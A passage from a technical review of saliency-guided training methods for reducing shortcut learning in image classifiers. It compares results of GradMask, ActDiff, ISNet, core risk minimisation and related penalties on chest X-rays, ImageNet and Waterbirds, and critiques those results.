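Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the *site task*, the network looks for an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest from Spain and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts come from PadChest and 90% of the others from NIH. The validation and test sets reverse these shares. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on new images with the training proportions and 0.10 on the test images. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the image.

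In the *view task*, the network must detect pneumonia in X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this difference a well-documented source of shift between collections. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases were taken in one direction, and in the validation and test sets 90% were taken in the other. The masks are boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

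To measure saliency overlap, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of the most salient pixels as the mask contains. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them, a ratio called *intersection over union*. If the mask covered a share f of the picture, a random map would score about f/(2 − f). This chance score depends on the mask's size, so the overlaps of the two tasks can't be compared.

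In the table, "no link" means disease was unrelated to site or view in both training and testing, and "reversed" means the link changed direction between training and testing. The overlaps come from input gradients in the reversed condition, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Training | Site: AUC, no link | Site: AUC, reversed | Site: overlap | View: AUC, no link | View: AUC, reversed | View: overlap |
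|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 (0.03) | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.93 | 0.57 (0.09) | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.21 (0.04) | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 (0.03) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.17 |
| Masked images | 0.90 | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 (0.16) | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.10 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 (0.05) | 0.08 |

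On the site task, GradMask raised the overlap by 0.17, about 15 standard errors, but raised the AUC by only 0.04, about two standard errors. Masked training had the highest average AUC even though its overlap was slightly below that of ordinary training. No method came close to the AUC of 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the link.

On the view task, GradMask had the highest overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.68 with slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. ActDiff's overlap was also lower with two other kinds of saliency map, one of which records how the output changes when squares of the image are covered.

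Viviano and colleagues conclude that accuracy under a shift can improve without better-placed saliency, and that better-placed saliency can bring little gain in accuracy. The relation they saw between the two with the crosses was absent on the X-rays across all seeds. GradMask alone is less clear evidence against saliency maps, because it raised both overlap and AUC on both reversed tasks. The conclusion depends heavily on masked training and on ActDiff's result with the two views.

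GradMask's earlier results were also mixed. Simpson and colleagues tested it on four sets of medical images with only 64 or 128 training samples and no deliberate distribution shift. AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver images and by about 0.01 on pancreas and heart images, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumour images. Random variation would not easily explain either the liver gain or the brain tumour loss.

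### Learning rates and validation images

ActDiff's penalty may have had little effect on its AUC of 0.68 on the view task. In a second search over a wider range of settings, Viviano and colleagues obtained 0.71 with λ close to 10⁻¹². The distance between the activations would have to be about a trillion for such a penalty to match a cross-entropy of 1. They suggest that the small masks make the penalty strong even when λ is tiny, but the learning rate seems a more likely cause. It was 0.000017 in that experiment and 0.01 for ordinary training. Running ordinary training at the lower rate would be a simple check.

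The choice of validation images could also have inflated the score. Viviano and colleagues chose λ, the learning rate and the stopping point on images with the reversed link. Early in training, a network might by chance link the view to the label in the opposite way from the training images. It would do well on the reversed validation images, and early stopping could select it even though it had learned little about pneumonia. This would explain why ActDiff scored higher with the reversed link than without any link (0.60).

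Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They gave the validation images the same link as the training images, fixed λ at 1 for every method that uses it, and kept the other settings. ActDiff's test AUC on the view task fell to 0.33, although its λ had changed only from 1.6 to 1. GradMask and ordinary training both scored 0.37. Ordinary training had improved from 0.20, which is odd because the new validation images should be less useful for finding a network that copes with the reversal. Results on this task evidently depend heavily on when training stops.

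Results were steadier on the site task. With the same change, GradMask scored 0.74 and masked training 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Validation AUC was 0.96 for ordinary training and 0.98 for GradMask, so it did not reveal the problem. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing λ on images from a different environment, which does not require knowing the shortcut in advance but does require X-rays from more than one hospital.

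The main comparison was unlikely to show a benefit from RRR, because the search selected a λ of 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, on both reversed tasks. But RRR also failed to help at λ = 1, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.36, so a weak penalty does not fully explain the result.

### Shortcuts inside the mask

A saliency penalty can't remove a shortcut that lies inside the mask. A scanner may leave the same fine texture across the whole image, including the heart and lungs. A network could then recognise the scanner from the lungs alone, and its saliency map would look sensible. In the view task, the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so part of the shortcut was in the region doctors examine.

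Masked training on the site task gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because the network never saw the real edges of an X-ray during training. Without the link it scored 0.90, only 0.03 below ordinary training, so the change to whole images at test time did little harm. With the link reversed it scored 0.77. Most of this 0.13 drop probably comes from signs of the hospital inside the circle, or from the brightness of the edges, which shuffling preserves. Ordinary training lost 0.23, so these shortcuts could account for around half of its drop.

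The same networks had strong saliency on the shoulders, although they had never seen an intact shoulder outside the circle. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond outside it, so a filter that detects a texture in the chest may also respond to a shoulder. Saliency outside the mask does not prove that the network learned its shortcut there.

Viviano and colleagues smoothed their gradient maps, removed a pooling layer that had made the maps noisy, and used the map based on covering squares, which needs no gradients. The relation between overlap and AUC remained weak with all three kinds of map, which is evidence against noisy gradients as the reason. Noise could still have made the gradient penalties less effective during training. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation for weak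 results on some natural images, where unstable saliency might even strengthen a shortcut.

### Saliency as a warning of wrong diagnoses

Newer evidence also casts doubt on saliency maps as a check on individual predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a 121-layer convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays. They tested each network on images from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how concentrated its saliency was in the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image.

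If plausible maps went with correct findings, this measure would separate correct findings from false alarms. For the DenseNet-121, it did so with an AUC of 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the saliency measure to an error detector based on confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

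Viviano and colleagues compared different networks, whereas Chapagai and colleagues compared predictions from the same network and didn't use a saliency penalty. Their results therefore show that a plausible saliency map is poor evidence that a diagnosis is right, but not that saliency penalties fail.

### ISNet and layer-wise relevance propagation

More encouraging results come from a penalty that uses a different kind of saliency map. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) introduced ISNet (implicit segmentation neural network), an ordinary classifier trained with a special loss. Like the other saliency penalties, it needs masks only during training, and the finished network runs as fast as one trained without the penalty.

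ISNet's maps come from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with one of the network's logits and divides its value among the neurons of the layer before, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and is connected to neuron k by the weight wⱼₖ, its share of the relevance R is

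Rⱼ = Σₖ [wⱼₖaⱼ / (zₖ ± ε)] Rₖ

Here zₖ is the sum of all contributions wⱼₖaⱼ to neuron k, including a constant term, and the sign before ε matches the sign of zₖ. The small constant ε, 0.01 in ISNet, limits the relevance passing through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, and is unrelated to label smoothing. With ε = 0 in a network of standard ReLU neurons, the result equals the input gradient multiplied by the pixel value, which is much noisier in deep networks.

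Suppose a neuron receives a contribution of 3 from the lungs and 1 from a hospital mark, and has a relevance of 4. Ignoring ε, LRP passes 3 to the lungs and 1 to the mark. ISNet divides the size of the background relevance by the average size in the foreground, and combines the resulting values into a score r that gives extra weight to the largest ones. With the usual settings, the background penalty simplifies to

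ln(1 + r)

If r is 1, the penalty is 0.69, and if r is 0.1, it is 0.10. Halving all the relevance leaves r unchanged, so the network can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking its logits, as it can with the gradient penalties. A second term keeps the total foreground relevance within a preset range.

ISNet applies the penalty to a separate map for every class. If it penalised only one class's map, the network could use a hospital mark to lower the logits of the other classes. This would favour that class without producing any background relevance in its map.

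### ISNet on X-rays from other hospitals

Bassi and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Public COVID-19 collections contained few images of patients without COVID-19, so the team, like most researchers, combined collections from different hospitals, which closely linked hospital to diagnosis. The test images came from other hospitals and cities. For a second task, the team combined tuberculosis images from one collection with healthy images from another.

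They also planted a triangle, circle or square in the background of the COVID-19 images as a shortcut that identified the class. They then tested on images with the same shapes, no shapes or misleading shapes. "Segment, then classify" uses one network to cut out the lungs and another to classify them. All figures are macro-averaged F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

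| Training | Planted shapes, as in training | Shapes removed | Misleading shapes | COVID-19, other hospitals | Tuberculosis, same sources | Tuberculosis, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 | above 0.985 | 0.566 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.955 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.974 | 0.738 |

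The planted shapes had no measurable effect on ISNet's score. This is stronger evidence than a clean saliency map, because it comes from changing the background and observing the predictions. In the COVID-19 task without planted shapes, the ordinary network labelled 608 of 1,295 pneumonia images from other hospitals as COVID-19, while ISNet mislabelled four that way. On tuberculosis, ISNet was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on images from the training sources but 17 points better on images from elsewhere.

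Cutting out the lungs before classification also made the network insensitive to the planted shapes, but it generalised less well than ISNet. Bassi and colleagues suggest that such a network may use the shape of the cut-out as a new shortcut. This method also needs the network that cuts out the lungs at test time. When they gave the COVID-19 classifier whole images instead of cut-out lungs, F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Masked training in Viviano and colleagues' view task may have failed for a similar reason, since the training and test images looked very different.

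Bassi and colleagues also replaced LRP with the gradient multiplied by the input while keeping the rest of ISNet's method. With a 19-layer network and a small set of dog pictures, both versions scored about 0.55 when misleading shapes were present. With the 121-layer network and the COVID-19 images, the gradient version scored 0.417 and the LRP version 0.775. This supports the view that noisy gradients weaken penalties in deep networks, though the two tests also used different images. Noisy gradients are a less convincing explanation for Viviano and colleagues' results, because their network had only 18 layers.

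ISNet is slow to train when there are many classes because it needs one map per class. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, proposed three versions that need only one or two maps per image. On the COVID-19 images from other hospitals, these versions scored between 0.715 and 0.770, close to the original ISNet. On 120 dog breeds, training took about a day instead of an estimated two months. In that experiment, the network trained with RRR reduced the penalty by shrinking its gradients everywhere instead of relying more on the dogs. ISNet's ratio prevents a network from reducing the penalty this way.

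### What differs between the X-ray studies

ISNet's success is consistent with the weak relation that Viviano and colleagues found between saliency placement and generalisation across many networks. Bassi and colleagues showed that one particular penalty improved generalisation, but did not test whether saliency overlap predicts accuracy across networks. They also made their heatmaps with LRP, the method ISNet's penalty uses, so clean maps were to be expected.

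The shortcuts and masks differed too. Bassi and colleagues used lung outlines, which exclude lettering, shoulders and other marks of the hospital. In Viviano and colleagues' site task, the circular mask still contained much of the body around the heart and lungs. They also reversed the link at test time, so any shortcut a network had learned inside the mask would mislead it. At a new hospital, the same shortcut might be missing, which usually does less harm.

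ISNet may also be easier to tune. During training, Bassi and colleagues kept the network with the lowest total loss on held-out images, which includes the background penalty. They would therefore not automatically keep a network that classified these images accurately by their background.

RRR is the only saliency penalty in both comparisons. It did not help on either of Viviano and colleagues' tasks and made almost no difference on COVID-19, but it raised F1 by about 10 points on tuberculosis X-rays from other sources. Some X-ray shortcuts may be easier to suppress than others. Neither comparison includes GradMask or ActDiff alongside ISNet, so it is unclear how much of ISNet's advantage comes from LRP and how much from the data and masks. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), a more recent paper on saliency-guided training, doesn't settle this either, because it uses chest X-rays only for tests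 within the training distribution.

The size of ISNet's advantage is also less certain than the published intervals suggest, because they account for the limited number of test images but not for variation between training runs. On the site task, the AUC of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. ISNet's AUC was higher than that of ordinary training by 0.14 on COVID-19 and 0.23 on tuberculosis. Those differences are probably too large to be due to a lucky run, but smaller differences between the methods could be.

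## Saliency penalties on ImageNet

Researchers can outline the lungs on a few thousand X-rays, but ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, of 1,000 kinds of object, are too many to outline. Singla and colleagues used their soft masks to train networks to rely on the object. They call this *core risk minimisation*, and it minimises ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over images with random noise added outside the core region.

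### Soft masks from judgements about neurons

The masks extend a method that Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, first applied to 232 classes. It starts from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because single neurons in the last hidden layer of such a network often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The steps are:

1. For each class, multiply each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class's logit, and keep the five neurons with the largest products.
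2. Show five crowd workers the images that activate a neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responds. Ask whether the highlighted pattern belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background.
3. Count the neuron as core for that class if most workers choose the main object, and as spurious if most choose one of the other answers.
4. For other images of the class, scale the neuron's activation map to values between 0 and 1 and stretch it to the size of the picture. If the neuron is core, this map is a soft mask of the core region.

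A few answers about one neuron therefore provide masks for hundreds of images. When Singla and colleagues extended the method to all 1,000 classes, workers judged 4,370 class-neuron pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another, as with one that seems to respond to mountains, which is core for *volcano* but spurious for *marmot*. For 15 classes, workers judged all five neurons spurious, so those classes have no core masks.

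To check that each neuron's maps showed the same pattern across images, workers compared 15 maps from the 260 images that activated the neuron most. For 96.5% of the core pairs, most workers saw the same pattern in all 15, which gives about 1.1 million validated masks. Training also used masks from images outside the top 260, and those masks may be less accurate.

### Accuracy under noise outside the object

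To measure how much a network relies on the rest of the image, Singla and colleagues add noise there and count the errors:

x* = x + σ(1 − c)·z

Here c is the core mask, z is standard normal noise, and σ is 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the noise typically changes a pixel by a quarter of the full range. Each mask is first widened by up to 30 pixels in every direction, because the raw masks often miss parts of the object. *Core accuracy* is accuracy on these noisy images, averaged over the classes. *Spurious accuracy* is the same measure with the noise on the core region instead. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

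Singla and Feizi found, for example, that adding noise to any one of the spurious features of the class *drake* lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any one of the core features lowered it by less than 5%.

Comparing networks is harder, because some tolerate noise anywhere. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for the same average ā:

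relative core sensitivity = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

A pre-trained ResNet-50 had a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, for a relative core sensitivity of 0.46. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, had a core accuracy of 94.6% and a spurious accuracy of 91.6%, for a relative core sensitivity of 0.22. Across 42 pre-trained networks, the average relative core sensitivity was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features.

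That conclusion is somewhat uncertain. Noise over the object lowered DeiT-B's score by only four points, so the test is weak evidence of which pixels the model normally uses. The test images also come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the pre-trained networks had already been trained on them.

### Noise and gradient penalties in training

The first training method adds the same kind of noise outside the core region during training. The second is a saliency penalty on the squared gradient of the cross-entropy there. For a linear model the two are closely related. If the output is Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ and the loss is squared error, averaging the loss over the noise gives

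loss without noise + σ² Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ)² wⱼ²

The noise therefore acts as weight decay on the pixels outside the object, much as a gradient penalty does. The two methods differ in a deep network because the noise also exposes the network to larger changes in the pixels.

Singla and colleagues report that networks overfit to the noise and lose accuracy on clean pictures, but they give no figures for constant noise. Accuracy probably drops for several reasons. A network trained only on noisy pictures never sees an intact background, so ordinary test pictures are unfamiliar. A ResNet-50 also rescales its activations with averages from training, which would not fit noise-free pictures. The noise also shows where the object is, so the network could learn to find the clean patch instead of the object, and clean test pictures have no such patch. The patch might also reveal the class, because its shape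 comes from neurons selected for the true class.

Adding noise to only about half of the batches, chosen at random, gave a better balance. Training then minimises the average of the clean and noisy losses, so the network has to classify both images with a disturbed background and intact images in which no noise marks the object.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 15 passes through the data, without data augmentation. Their results, in per cent, are averages over four runs, with the spread between runs in brackets:

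| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Change in core accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 (0.7) | 52.0 (2.0) | 12.1 (1.8) | – | – |
| Noise in half the batches | 73.7 (0.7) | 59.2 (6.4) | 11.5 (5.7) | −0.6 | +7.2 |
| Saliency penalty | 75.1 (0.1) | 54.4 (1.7) | 12.4 (2.4) | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| Both | 75.0 (0.2) | 63.9 (2.9) | 9.0 (3.0) | +0.6 | +11.8 |

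The noise on its own raised core accuracy by 7.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The saliency penalty and the combination raised both. If the spreads are standard deviations, the combination's gain in core accuracy is nearly seven standard errors, but the other gains and the loss in clean accuracy are all about two or less. Training was short and used no augmentation, which left room for any regulariser to improve clean accuracy, so the small gains there might disappear with a stronger training recipe.

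The combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, possibly because noise makes the network less confident, which would keep a penalty on the gradient of the loss active for longer. But the results vary too much between runs to establish that the two methods reinforce each other.

### Noise compared with a new background

A network with high core accuracy may still fail when the background is swapped. Noise disturbs fine texture but leaves broad colours almost intact. Averaged over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 shifts the colour by only about 0.0025. A network that recognised gulls by a large blue area could therefore keep its core accuracy but misclassify a gull in a wood. Noise also isn't associated with a particular wrong class, as a forest behind a waterbird is. Low core accuracy doesn't prove that a network relied on the background either, since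 it might misclassify noisy pictures because the noise produces strange activations.

The noise method also trains on nearly the same disturbance that the test uses. General tolerance of noise can't fully explain the gain, because it should have raised spurious accuracy too, and it didn't. But the network may have learned to ignore noisy regions, which would raise core accuracy without reducing its use of a clean background. The saliency penalty alone is a fairer comparison because it involves no noise in training. Its gain was only 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Singla and colleagues report no results on swapped backgrounds. Measuring the background gap of their four kinds of network on ImageNet-9 would show how much of the gain carries over to such images.

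They also examined the adversarially trained ResNet-50's errors without using noise. For each class, they compared the pictures that the network wrongly assigned to that class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures activated the class's spurious features more and its core features less, so the spurious features probably caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped. A flame, for instance, can help the network recognize a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame. A network that made no use of context would therefore misclassify some ordinary photographs that this one classifies correctly.

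### Gradient penalties without masks

A penalty on the whole picture avoids the need for masks. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared two such penalties. *Input-gradient regularisation* penalises the gradient of one class's logit with respect to all pixels. Their own method, *marginal-density smoothing*, penalises the gradient of

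log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Yang and colleagues treat exp(zₖ) as proportional to the probability density of the image together with class k. Summing over the classes gives the density of the image alone, called the *marginal density*. The gradient of its logarithm is Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ, the average of the logits' gradients weighted by the predicted probabilities. They argue that a penalty on one class's logit leaves out features that have an unstable influence on other classes.

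However, a network could avoid this penalty without changing any prediction. Subtracting log Σₖ exp(zₖ) from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities the same but makes the exponentiated logits sum to 1 for every image. The gradient of that sum is then zero, even if the probabilities depend entirely on the background. Any benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects the course of training, or from limits on what the network can compute.

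Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-34s on Waterbirds and on CelebA-Hair, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the shortcut. The accuracies are in per cent, with the published spreads in brackets:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | CelebA-Hair, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.9 (0.1) | 87.7 (0.1) | 49.9 (8.7) | 94.9 (0.4) |
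| Input-gradient regularisation | 58.2 (1.2) | 85.5 (0.3) | 82.7 (3.6) | 92.1 (2.2) |
| Marginal-density smoothing | 63.8 (2.8) | 86.5 (0.4) | 85.6 (5.4) | 92.3 (1.4) |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 63.6 (0.2) | 87.6 (0.1) | 59.4 (6.0) | 95.0 (0.2) |

On Waterbirds, input-gradient regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points. Marginal-density smoothing raised it by 0.9 points, well within its spread of 2.8, and lowered overall accuracy by 1.2. On CelebA-Hair, both penalties raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points and lowered overall accuracy by less than three.

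The size of the features might explain the contrast. Suppose a feature covers n pixels and changes each by d. To move a logit by Δ, a linear model needs a total squared gradient of at least Δ²/(nd²), so a feature that covers four times as many pixels has a quarter of the minimum penalty. Hair colour covers a large, uniform area, while many signs of gender are small details of the face. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird, so a penalty on all pixels could favour the shortcut. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

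The last, unlabelled row of their results appears to combine marginal-density smoothing with group distributionally robust optimisation. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, ten points above either method alone but the same as Kirichenko and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust optimisation baseline was also weak, 21 points below Sagawa and colleagues' result with strong weight decay.

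### Explanation-guided training on changed backgrounds

More recent methods train with saliency maps that are less noisy than input gradients, and they often need less annotation. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tested them on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. It used B-cos networks, which have saliency maps built in, and bounding boxes for only 1% of the training images.

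One loss, called Energy, rewards saliency inside the box but does not specify how it should be spread there. It raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, a gain of more than five standard errors over four runs. A loss that rewards saliency across the entire box reached 51.1%. Still, 56.1% is only a little better than guessing between two classes, and far below what Roder and Schweighofer later achieved by swapping backgrounds. Enlarging the boxes by half barely affected the Energy loss in experiments on other photographs. In the same paper, better-placed saliency generally lowered accuracy somewhat on photographs without a shift.

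*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) provides direct evidence from ImageNet-9. People only answer yes or no about a network's saliency maps, and training uses one loss term for relevant areas and one for irrelevant areas. With both terms, Mixed-Rand accuracy was 80.9% and the background gap was 8.5 points. With one term removed, they were 78.7% and 11.9 points. The gap is Mixed-Same accuracy minus Mixed-Rand accuracy, so Mixed-Same accuracy must have been about 89.4% with both terms and 90.6% with one removed. Using both terms therefore lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds and raised it on random ones. Chang and colleagues looked for this pattern, but their saliency penalty did not produce it.

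*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applies a penalty based on relevance propagation, like ISNet's, to vision transformers. A language model lists visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. Fine-tuning then raises the relevance of those parts and lowers it elsewhere, while another loss term preserves the network's original predictions. Fine-tuning takes only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

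They also tried masks of the whole object. These are their accuracies in per cent on ordinary ImageNet validation images, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and on ObjectNet:

| Network and masks | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| ViT-B, whole objects | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 |
| ViT-B, parts | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 |
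| DINOv2, before fine-tuning | 83.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 |
| DINOv2, whole objects | 82.0 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
| DINOv2, parts | 83.6 | 27.9 | 43.9 |

Fine-tuning with whole-object masks raised accuracy on ObjectNet by more than six points and lowered it on ordinary images by about one point. Masks of parts raised ObjectNet accuracy slightly more, with no loss on ordinary images. Accuracy improved about as much on classes left out of fine-tuning as on the 500 classes included, so the networks did not just learn new details of those 500.

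Whether the gains come from ignoring the background is less certain, since ObjectNet also varies the angle of view. When Elisha and colleagues removed the term that lowers relevance outside the parts, ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet fell only from 42.3% to 41.7%, though on ImageNet-A it fell from 24.1% to 19.1%. Their tables are also inconsistent, as the main results list 54.3% on ObjectNet for ViT-B with part masks, 12 points above the figure in the comparison of masks, a difference larger than the gain itself. Testing these networks on ImageNet-9 would help show whether the gains come from ignoring the background.

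Other recent tests involve different distribution shifts. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses saliency maps to create altered training images for a CLIP transformer. Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Renditions change how the object itself looks, so the gain does not show whether the model relies less on the background. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises evidence outside the object and obtains better-placed saliency, but acknowledges that this alone does not show less reliance on the background.

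Saliency maps can still track a shortcut when the data change and no penalty acts on the maps. *Attention IoU* (2025) varied the share of Waterbirds training images that show a bird on its usual background from 50% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the saliency moved from the bird to the background. Chang and colleagues compared training methods, some of which acted on gradients directly, and found only a weak relation between saliency and reliance on the shortcut. Saliency maps may be more informative when the network has not been trained to improve them.

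The birds in Waterbirds also tend to be in the middle of the picture, which can make any method that concentrates on the object look better than it is. *A²* (2026) crops images around the regions that receive most attention in DINOv2 transformers. With the smallest network, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 78.7% for cropping to the centre. With the largest, the centre crop did better, at 94.9% compared with 89.9%. A saliency penalty could therefore raise accuracy on Waterbirds partly by making a network favour the centre, which would not help with an animal at the edge of a camera-trap picture.
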